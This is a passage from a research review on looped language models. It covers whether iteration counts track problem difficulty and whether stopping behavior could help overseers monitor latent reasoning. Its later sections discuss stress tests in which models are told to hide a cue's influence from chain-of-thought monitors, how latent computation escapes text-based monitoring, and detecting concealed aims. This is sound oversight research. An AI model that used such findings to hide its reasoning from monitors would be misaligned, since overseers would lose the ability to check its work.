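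A trained halting head doesn't always learn to use more iterations on harder problems. On one of Movahedi and colleagues' rearrangement tasks, FPRM used more iterations on longer sequences. TRM, with its trained halting head, did so in only a few training runs, and in the others it always used the maximum number of iterations.

### Problems that people find hard

Olszowiec and colleagues report the clearest negative result. They ran eight looped language models on 270 competition problems from MATH, graded from level 1 to level 5. Between levels 1 and 5, the number of top-token changes per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of tokens whose state settled differed by less than 3 percentage points. The iteration at which the halting head's output peaked moved only from 3.15 to 3.23 in Ouro-1.4B, counting the first iteration as 0, and did not move in the other Ouro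 models.

The exception was Huginn on arithmetic. Its top token changed 1.3 times per token on problems with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. Longer numbers require more carrying, so this fits the evidence on dependent steps.

Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that models would need explicit training to adapt their computation to difficulty. Ouro's head received such training, but its target was each token's prediction loss rather than the difficulty of the whole problem. MATH's levels also reflect what people find hard, and a level 5 problem may need an unusual idea more than a long calculation. That can only be part of the explanation, because harder competition problems usually take more steps.

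### Problems that models get wrong

Gan and colleagues' main test contained 10,027 decisions from 59 sources, including logic puzzles, long documents and general knowledge. Accuracy rose from 58.4% after one iteration to 70.4% after three and 72.0% after eight. To measure difficulty independently of their model, they counted how many of three non-looped models answered each item correctly.

| Ordinary models that were right | Share of items | Decision iteration | First answer never changed | Head stops at |
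|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 45.5% | 1.41 | 80.8% | 4.17 |
| two | 22.9% | 2.39 | 41.4% | 4.67 |
| one | 16.0% | 3.01 | 27.5% | 4.85 |
| none | 15.6% | 2.80 | 39.0% | 4.78 |

The decision iteration more than doubles between the first and third rows, then falls slightly for the items that no ordinary model solved. SanSi answers only 19.8% of those items correctly, and it often keeps a wrong first answer.

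The table shows that the dip comes entirely from items whose first answer never changed. These items have a decision iteration of 1, and removing them leaves averages of about 3.1, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.0 for the four rows. Among answers that did change, the hardest items were therefore decided last on average.

The same calculation shows that roughly 70% of the increase from 1.41 to 3.01 reflects how often the first answer changed, rather than how long the model deliberated. If answers to the third group had changed no later than answers to the first, the third group's average would still have been about 2.5. How often the first answer changes is closely tied to accuracy, because the model can correct a wrong first answer only by changing it. The first answer was right on 86% of the items that all three ordinary models solved and on 28% of those that only one solved.

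Late decisions were also less reliable. SanSi was right on 82.2% of the items whose answer never changed, but on 35.6% of those decided at the eighth iteration. The model's confidence predicted errors better than the decision iteration did. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one was decided later 68.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and had lower confidence 79.5% of the time.

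The number of iterations also stops tracking difficulty when other models fail. In the Boxoban games that *Looped Actor* lost, it had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes remaining. Similarly, for written reasoning, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that some models generated less text on harder problems in their failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest of four levels to 73,900 at the hardest. The paper's simplest interpretation is that the models abandon lines of reasoning sooner. With either kind of reasoning, a short run can mean that the problem was easy or that the model made no progress on it.

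Training can tie stopping more directly to the model's own errors. *SLPO* (2026) describes a model that reasons in a sequence of latent vectors and runs longer on problems it fails more often over 32 attempts. The researchers had trained its stopping rule on whether answers were correct after different amounts of latent reasoning, so the result doesn't show that iteration tracks failure without such training.

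### Unfamiliar problems

There is weaker evidence that the number of iterations tracks how unfamiliar a problem is. Gan and colleagues grouped their test items by distance from the training data. Ouro's head stopped after an average of 4.14 iterations on new items from the training sources, 4.42 on harder or reworded versions of familiar tasks, and 4.62 on sources the fine-tuning had not used. SanSi's accuracy was almost the same on the last two groups, at 67.7% and 68.0%, so error rates alone do not explain why the head stopped later on the unused sources. But those sources contained different kinds of question, including all the questions on general knowledge, which may account for the difference of 0.2 iterations.

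The step-counting tasks are a second check, because problems with more than eight steps were longer than any in training. If unfamiliarity had much effect, the decision iteration should jump between eight and nine steps. It rose from 2.3 to 2.7 on liar chains and stayed at 3.0 on object swaps, in line with the gradual rise on either side.

### Why Ouro gives two different results

SanSi and one of Olszowiec and colleagues' models are both built on Ouro-1.4B, but the number of iterations rises with problem difficulty in one study and barely changes in the other. Differences in how the studies measured iterations may explain much of this discrepancy.

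Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over every token of a written solution, whereas SanSi makes one decision per problem. Suppose a hard problem has a 200-token solution in which five tokens determine the method, and the top choice for each of those tokens changes three more times than it would in an easy problem. The average would rise by 15/200, or 0.075 changes per token, which is within the range that Olszowiec and colleagues observed. Their result is therefore consistent with a few tokens needing much more work.

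A model that writes out its reasoning can also handle harder problems by writing more. If a level 5 solution is four times as long as a level 1 solution, the model does four times as much work even when the average number of iterations per token is the same. SanSi cannot do this because it has to answer immediately. LOTUS-3B, which also needs more iterations for longer problems, reasons in latent vectors too.

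Training depth also limits how much the iteration count can rise with difficulty. Ouro's head learned to distribute its stopping probability over four iterations. On MATH, the distribution peaked near the end of that range at every difficulty level, so it had little room to shift later for harder problems. SanSi trained with eight iterations, but its head was still close to the limit on the longest liar chains, at 7.7, so the true relation between difficulty and iterations could be steeper than it appears in the table.

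Changing the training objective can change the number of iterations on the same problems, as it did in Popescu and colleagues' modular-arithmetic networks. An iteration count is therefore meaningful only when compared with the same model's counts on other problems.

### Input length and kinds of token

Harder problems often have longer inputs. In SanSi's liar chains, each extra step adds a relevant statement and an irrelevant one. In Kohli and colleagues' task, each extra lookup adds a token to the question. A halting head could therefore learn to set the number of iterations based on input length rather than the number of steps required.

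Input length can't explain every result, because Sudoku grids always have 81 cells and Boxoban boards are all the same size. But these inputs have other visible cues, such as how many cells are empty in a Sudoku grid or how many boxes are already on their targets in Boxoban.

The number of iterations also depends on the kind of token. When Logan stopped each token separately in a small model trained on educational web text, spaces took an average of 3.58 iterations, numbers 3.81, punctuation 4.16 and words 4.25. In a model trained on children's stories, numbers took the most iterations. Logan suggests that the stories contain simple arithmetic that extra iterations help with, whereas numbers on the web are often rare and isolated, so extra iterations cannot make them easier to predict.

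Two sets of problems can therefore differ in average iterations just because they use different vocabulary. In Logan's web-text model, replacing numbers with words at a tenth of positions would raise the average by about 0.04 iterations. That is half the shift in Ouro's head between MATH levels, although the models are too different to compare directly. Huginn's result on arithmetic has the same weakness. Answers to three-digit problems contain more digits, and Yu and colleagues found that numbers are common among the tokens where Huginn's lead over the alternatives shrinks in later iterations.

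### What a sound test would hold fixed

A sound test would vary one kind of difficulty at a time. Liar chains could be adapted for this by giving every problem 32 statements and the same range of names and wordings, and varying only how many statements bear on the question (2, 4, 8 or 16). Gan and colleagues came close to this design, but they increased the irrelevant statements along with the relevant ones. To test unfamiliarity, experimenters could keep the number of relevant statements fixed and change only the wording.

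To test whether iteration count tracks difficulty, the model should answer in a single token, so that it cannot spread the work over written reasoning and the hard part is not lost in an average over many tokens. The same trained model should handle all the problems, with an exit rule fixed in advance and a maximum number of iterations well above what the longest chain needs. Experimenters should report right and wrong answers separately, because the relation between difficulty and iteration count can disappear when a model fails. For models that write out their reasoning, they should also report the total number of iterations over the whole solution.

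Even with these controls, a flat result would be ambiguous, because a model might work out every chain in the problem before it picks the one in the question. It would then do the same work whether 2 or 16 statements were relevant.

### Does a longer run mean search?

A model that searches, meaning that it considers several possibilities and rejects those that fail, would probably run longer when there are more possibilities to rule out. Several simpler processes would also produce longer runs on hard puzzles, so longer runs alone don't show that a model is searching.

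A network can need more iterations because it works through the input in order. The parity network of Kaissis and colleagues runs longer on longer strings, though it never has to consider an alternative. Iterations can also increase because information spreads gradually across the input. A network that marks the cells of a maze outward from the exit, one cell per iteration, takes longer when the path is longer, even if it never tries a dead end.

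Slow settling is another possibility, because a state can take many iterations to approach its fixed point even when the network isn't comparing alternatives. Kim's toy networks have only two possible answers, yet they slow down near the point where a decision loses its stability. FPRM could slow down in a similar way if a grid with fewer given digits constrains the state more weakly, so that errors shrink more slowly.

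Short runs do not rule out search either, because a network can examine many possibilities in parallel within one iteration. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained without step-by-step hints drifted towards parallel strategies.

Changing the latent state partway through a run provides better evidence than counting iterations. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested models that compute a series of latent states before answering questions about routes through a graph. It used pairs of eight-link problems that differed only in the connections at a chosen depth, and transplanted the latent state from one run into the other at different points. If a model works forward through the graph, the two runs should look alike until it reaches the changed connections, and only transplants after that point should switch the answer to the other problem's answer.

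One of the two latent designs clearly showed this pattern. The researchers call its method a "soft" forward search because a single latent state can cover more than one link, so the number of states does not equal the number of links. The experiment is good evidence that the model processes the graph in order, but it does not show that the model weighs several routes. To show that, an experimenter would need to find a rejected route in the latent state, strengthen it, and see whether the model then delays or changes its answer.

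## Can overseers use stopping behavior as a signal?

Unlike a chain of thought, latent iterations leave no text for a person or monitoring program to read. A program can still record when the top answer stopped changing, whether the state settled, and when an exit rule stopped the run. Recording these doesn't require interpreting the vectors, so overseers might hope to use them in place of text.

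Demand for such a signal is growing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take at most about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes in an issue brief that interpretability methods cannot yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring, and considers the harm to monitoring a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning.

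### Does looping make written reasoning less revealing?

Many looped models also write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether this text reveals less when the model runs for more iterations, using 865 questions across eight tasks. In five tasks, the prompt includes a cue in the form of the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, the cue is a condition the model should consider. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the cue and uses it to reach the answer. In stress tests, the prompt also tells the model to hide the cue's influence.

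The score allows for answers that the model would have got right anyway. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the cue and p₀ the share without it. The cue then accounts for at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers, and

score = share of correct answers that the monitor flags ÷ ((p₁ − p₀)/p₁), up to a maximum of 100%

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the cue and 40% without it. The cue then accounts for at least half of the correct answers the model gives with it, so a monitor that flags 40% of those answers scores 80% (40% divided by 50%). A score of 100% does not guarantee that the monitor caught every answer that relied on the cue, since flagging any half of the correct answers would be enough.

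The researchers ran the two Thinking versions of Ouro with four, six and eight iterations. On three tasks, scores in the stress tests fell as iterations were added. These are the figures for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking in one of the two stress tests:

| Task | Score, 4 iterations | Score, 8 iterations | Correct answers, 4 and 8 | Average tokens, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54% and 49% | 10,276 and 10,592 |
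| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52% and 59% | 7,082 and 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64% and 57% | 7,693 and 8,033 |

The chains of thought did not get shorter, and accuracy rose on one of the three tasks, so neither shorter text nor weaker performance easily explains the decline. On the other five tasks, the scores changed little.

The decline may not be due to extra computation itself, because six and eight iterations are beyond Ouro's training depth. The logic result also rests on few questions, since the score counts only those, out of 50, on which the cue helped at all three depths.

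A second comparison showed no general disadvantage for looped models. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a block of 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% in the same stress test, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differ in training data and ability, and Nanbeige4.2-3B uses only two iterations, so this comparison provides little evidence about models that use more.

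Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also cite a September 2026 forum post by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover, who studied looping through post-training. According to its title, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal ones "in a setting". A disadvantage in one setting is compatible with the mixed results on Ouro and Nanbeige.

In these tests, the software ran every token for the full number of iterations, so neither version of Ouro could stop early. The results give overseers a reason to want another signal, but they don't show whether stopping behavior could be one.

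### What a usable signal must do

A useful signal must predict something an overseer cares about, such as a wrong answer or a concealed aim. It must also add information beyond the model's confidence (the probability of its top answer), which is available without extra computation. Overseers can check this by comparing answers given with equal confidence. If the model is right 60% of the time at that confidence level whether it decides early or late, the decision iteration adds no information about whether the answer is right.

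A signal must also work on new kinds of input, and Pagadala's trained probe failed on a new benchmark. The signal must also stay reliable when the model is trained on it. If a developer rewards a model for settling quickly, the model may learn to settle quickly on wrong answers too. *Bypass Observation* (Tong and Yu, 2026) describes a similar risk for programs that decode a model's intermediate states. If training rewards the model based on such a program's output, the model may learn states that score well without reasoning any better. Training the program along with the model makes this worse, because the measurement can then change too.

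### Flagging unreliable answers

SanSi, the version of Ouro that chooses among listed options, provides enough data to calculate how well late decisions identify errors. Of 1,000 answerable questions, it gets about 284 wrong. About 567 of its answers never change after the first iteration, and 101 of these are wrong. The other 433 answers must therefore contain 183 errors. For a rule that flags every answer that changes:

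precision = wrong answers flagged / all answers flagged = 183/433 = 42%

recall = wrong answers flagged / all wrong answers = 183/284 = 64%

Flagging answers at random would have a precision of 28%, so the rule helps, but most of the answers it flags are right.

Stricter rules have higher precision and lower recall. About 98 answers differ between the fourth and eighth iterations. Of these, 40 go from wrong to right, 36 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another, so 58 of the 98 end up wrong. Of the answers that change at the eighth iteration, 64% are wrong. Gan and colleagues report that 89.1% of answers have settled by the fourth iteration, so at most 109 can change at the eighth.

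| Flag an answer if it | Answers flagged | Errors caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes after iteration 1 | 433 | 183 | 42% | 64% |
| differs between iterations 4 and 8 | 98 | 58 | 59% | 20% |
| changes at iteration 8 | at most 109 | at most 70 | 64% | at most 25% |

No rule of this kind can catch the 101 errors that never change, which are more than a third of the total.

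Confidence predicts SanSi's errors better than the decision iteration does, and the two overlap. Average confidence falls from 0.89 for answers that never change to 0.44 for those decided at the eighth iteration. But a fifth of SanSi's errors have a confidence of at least 0.9, and the decision iteration would be valuable if it could identify some of these.

The same pattern appears when a question lacks the evidence needed to answer it. Ouro's halting head stops after an average of 5.0 iterations on such questions, only slightly more than the 4.5 on answerable ones. Confidence, however, is a strong signal here. When a question with its key evidence is randomly paired with one without, SanSi's confidence is higher for the complete question 93.5% of the time.

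Records of individual iterations can make confidence more reliable. When Gan and colleagues averaged SanSi's probabilities over all eight iterations, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.3 to 4.4 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Averaging has better support than flagging late decisions, and it doesn't depend on when the answer was decided.

Flagging late decisions also conflicts with saving computation. Under Ouro's halting head, SanSi keeps its full accuracy with an average of 4.5 iterations, but an overseer cannot see a change at the eighth iteration if the run stops before then. An overseer who wants this signal has to run all the iterations, at least on a sample of questions.

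### States that fail to settle

In Huginn and the retrofitted models, a state that never settles is rare enough for an overseer to examine every case, but the rate depends on the prompt's wording. By Blayney and colleagues' figures, the same million school mathematics problems would produce about 7,600 alerts in Huginn with no text before the problem and 28,100 with the long persona prompt. An overseer would therefore have to set a separate expected rate for each kind of prompt.

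It is also unclear whether these alerts would identify bad answers. The best evidence that they might comes from small parity networks, in which low path-independence scores were associated with both divergence and wrong answers. No comparable result links Huginn's rare orbits to errors. The alerts would also miss every false fixed point.

For some models, an alert for failure to settle would be useless. By Olszowiec and colleagues' criterion, it would go off on 81 to 90% of Ouro-1.4B's tokens. It would also go off on every problem that the small parity network solves by orbiting instead of settling.

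A failure to settle is therefore better suited to detecting faults in a model that normally settles. If such a model suddenly triggers alerts more often on familiar prompts, the inputs, weights or software have changed, and an engineer can look for the cause without knowing whether any particular answer is wrong.

### How much hidden computation took place

An iteration count is most informative about how much computation happens between one written token and the next. If Ouro-1.4B runs its 24 layers four times, it can do at most 96 layers of sequential processing before it produces a token. If it stops after two iterations, the limit is 48. This limit follows from the number of layers and iterations, so it holds on new kinds of input, and a measure of confidence does not provide one.

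SanSi could follow longer liar chains with more iterations, up to four. A developer who wanted long deductions to appear in the text could therefore cap the iterations, at least for tasks like this one.

Redwood Research has proposed a measure called NLS depth as a proxy for how much opaque serial reasoning a model can perform, to help developers decide which models to train. The measure depends mainly on the architecture and does not reflect some post-training choices that may affect how readable the chain of thought is. A log of actual iterations would complement it by showing how much of the permitted depth each run used.

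Overseers have to get the iteration count from the program that runs the model, because a halting head's expected number of steps, and even a reported early exit, can differ from the number of iterations actually computed.

Counting iterations for each token can also underestimate the total depth. If a model stores separate keys and values for each iteration, a token's second iteration can use only what earlier tokens had computed by their second, so the longest hidden chain stays within 96 layers. If the model keeps only the keys and values from the last iteration, as some do to save memory, a new token's first iteration can use the finished states of earlier tokens. The hidden chain can grow by up to 96 layers with every token, reaching as many as 9,600 layers after 100 tokens. An overseer therefore needs to know how the model stores its keys and values as well as how often it iterates.

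Retraining can change how much each iteration accomplishes, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' networks, so a lower iteration count after retraining doesn't necessarily mean less hidden reasoning.

Even a few iterations can matter if the block is deep. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* uses Pachocki's public statement to estimate that Astra runs three or four iterations, and argues that total depth matters more than looping. If a model always runs the same number of iterations, as GLM-5.4 does, the count cannot help overseers distinguish one answer from another.

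### Concealed aims

No study supports using stopping behavior to detect concealed aims. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang came closest by testing whether models hid the influence of a cue, but they fixed the number of iterations and looked for evidence only in the text and final answers.

Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, examined the latent states directly. She used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a looped network of 2.3 million parameters on a task in which some inputs leaked information about the reward. She then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the state at each iteration, and every probe separated the two kinds of case perfectly. But probes on the network before reinforcement learning did just as well, and so did probes given only the encoded input. Checking only whether the input contained the leak worked almost as well. The probes' success is therefore no evidence that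 they detected anything the network had learned to do.

Iteration counts could mislead in the same way. If a model ran longer on prompts that tempt it to cheat, the cause might be a longer prompt or an unfamiliar instruction. There is also no clear reason to expect a concealed aim to take more iterations than an open one, since a harmful choice can be easy to make. More iterations don't necessarily mean more danger, either. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's responses became safer with more iterations, even beyond its training depth.

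Detection is even harder when the cases are rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 involves a concealed aim, and that a signal detected these aims as well as SanSi's changed answers detect errors. It would catch 64% of the real cases and flag about 35% of the other runs, so only about one in 5,500 flagged runs would be a real case.

A direct test would be to train some models to pursue a known hidden aim and otherwise identical models not to, then give them all the same prompts. If their decision iterations still differed after controlling for confidence, and the difference held on new prompts and after further training, an overseer could use it as a signal.

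### Objections to relying on stopping behavior

The iteration count measures how much a model computed but not what it computed, so adding up a bill and planning to falsify it could both take four iterations. An overseer could still use the count to choose which runs to examine, then decode the state after each iteration. Decoding can recover some of the content, as with "Tokyo" in Huginn's state, but it yields candidates for a single token rather than a coherent line of reasoning.

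Another difficulty is that the prediction for most tokens does not change after the first iteration. If the answer is already decided, later iterations may not affect it, and how they proceed may reveal nothing about why the model gave it. However, an overseer can concentrate on the few tokens that change late, or on hard tokens like those that Yu and colleagues found more often in Huginn's incorrect solutions. A token's later iterations also contribute to the prediction of later tokens, which is not measured by the iteration at which its own prediction settles.

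Developers train halting heads to balance prediction loss against computation, and that objective doesn't reward honesty. Overseers can instead read decision iterations from the outputs, or train a separate head for their own purpose, as TRM's head learns to predict whether a Sudoku grid is correct. Training such a head requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for Sudoku but very hard to get for concealed aims.

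Developers can also train a model to converge without changing what it computes in any way an overseer would value. Backpropagating through only the last few iterations encourages convergence, and a settled state may not show how the model reached its answer. Overseers can partly compensate by remeasuring normal convergence rates after every round of training and by comparing a model only with itself. To learn what the model computed, they would still need experiments that change the state partway through a run.

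### What an overseer could log now

Existing looped language models produce the data an overseer would need. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the latent states, attention weights, output scores and halting values at every iteration, without training any additional network. They did this in a separate pass over the finished text, so an overseer could audit a sample of responses later without slowing generation. If a model starts from a random state, the log should include the random seed so that the overseer can repeat the run.

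For each token, a basic record would contain:

- the top token and its probability after each iteration, which give the decision iteration
- the size of the last change in the state, relative to the size of the state
- the last change in the output distribution
- the halting head's probabilities, if there is a head, and the number of iterations actually run

Recording the top tokens and their probabilities takes little storage. With four iterations, the record needs about 24 bytes per token, or 240 kilobytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. Storing Huginn's full states for 32 iterations would take about 338 kilobytes per token, or 3.4 gigabytes for the same response. Overseers could keep the short record for every run and save full states only for runs they have reason to examine.

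The record should also mark tokens that stopped early, because their top choice might have changed again.

Measuring agreement between starts requires running the model several times from different random states. In models with input injection, agreement is almost guaranteed. These models were largely unaffected when Olszowiec and colleagues added noise fifty times as large as the starting state. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, although a rare disagreement may deserve attention. Ouro has no random start, and noise four times as large as its first state reduced its output to broken or unrelated text. For Ouro, comparing answers to reworded prompts would be more informative.

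Tong and Yu propose a more permanent version of such records. They would attach a read-only decoder to selected layers or iterations and never feed its output back into the model. In a looped model, the decoder would record how the predictions change over each run. Predictions that became stable could be one signal for stopping, while persistent oscillation could trigger more computation or an audit alert. To save space, the system could keep only entries that contain new information, or only the most recent part of each run.

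Decoding is the main cost. A transformer layer with d numbers per token needs about 12d² multiplications, and converting a state into scores for V vocabulary tokens needs dV more. Decoding after every layer therefore adds a fraction of roughly

dV / 12d² = V / 12d

to the computation. Using the exact layer sizes, Tong and Yu estimate an increase of 31% for Llama-2 70B and 241% for Llama-3 8B, which has a much larger vocabulary. Looped models can be cheaper to observe, because it is enough to decode once per iteration. With layers and a vocabulary like Llama-3 8B's, this would add about 10% for a block of 24 layers and 60% for a block of four.

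The audit alert is untested. Tong and Yu present it as a hypothesis and call for measuring how often it would raise false alarms or miss real problems. They warn that apparent convergence can mislead, because a small change in the state may later reverse a decision. They also warn that readable output may lead overseers to trust an incomplete picture too much. The records would need protection because they expose internal states that could help someone copy or attack the model.
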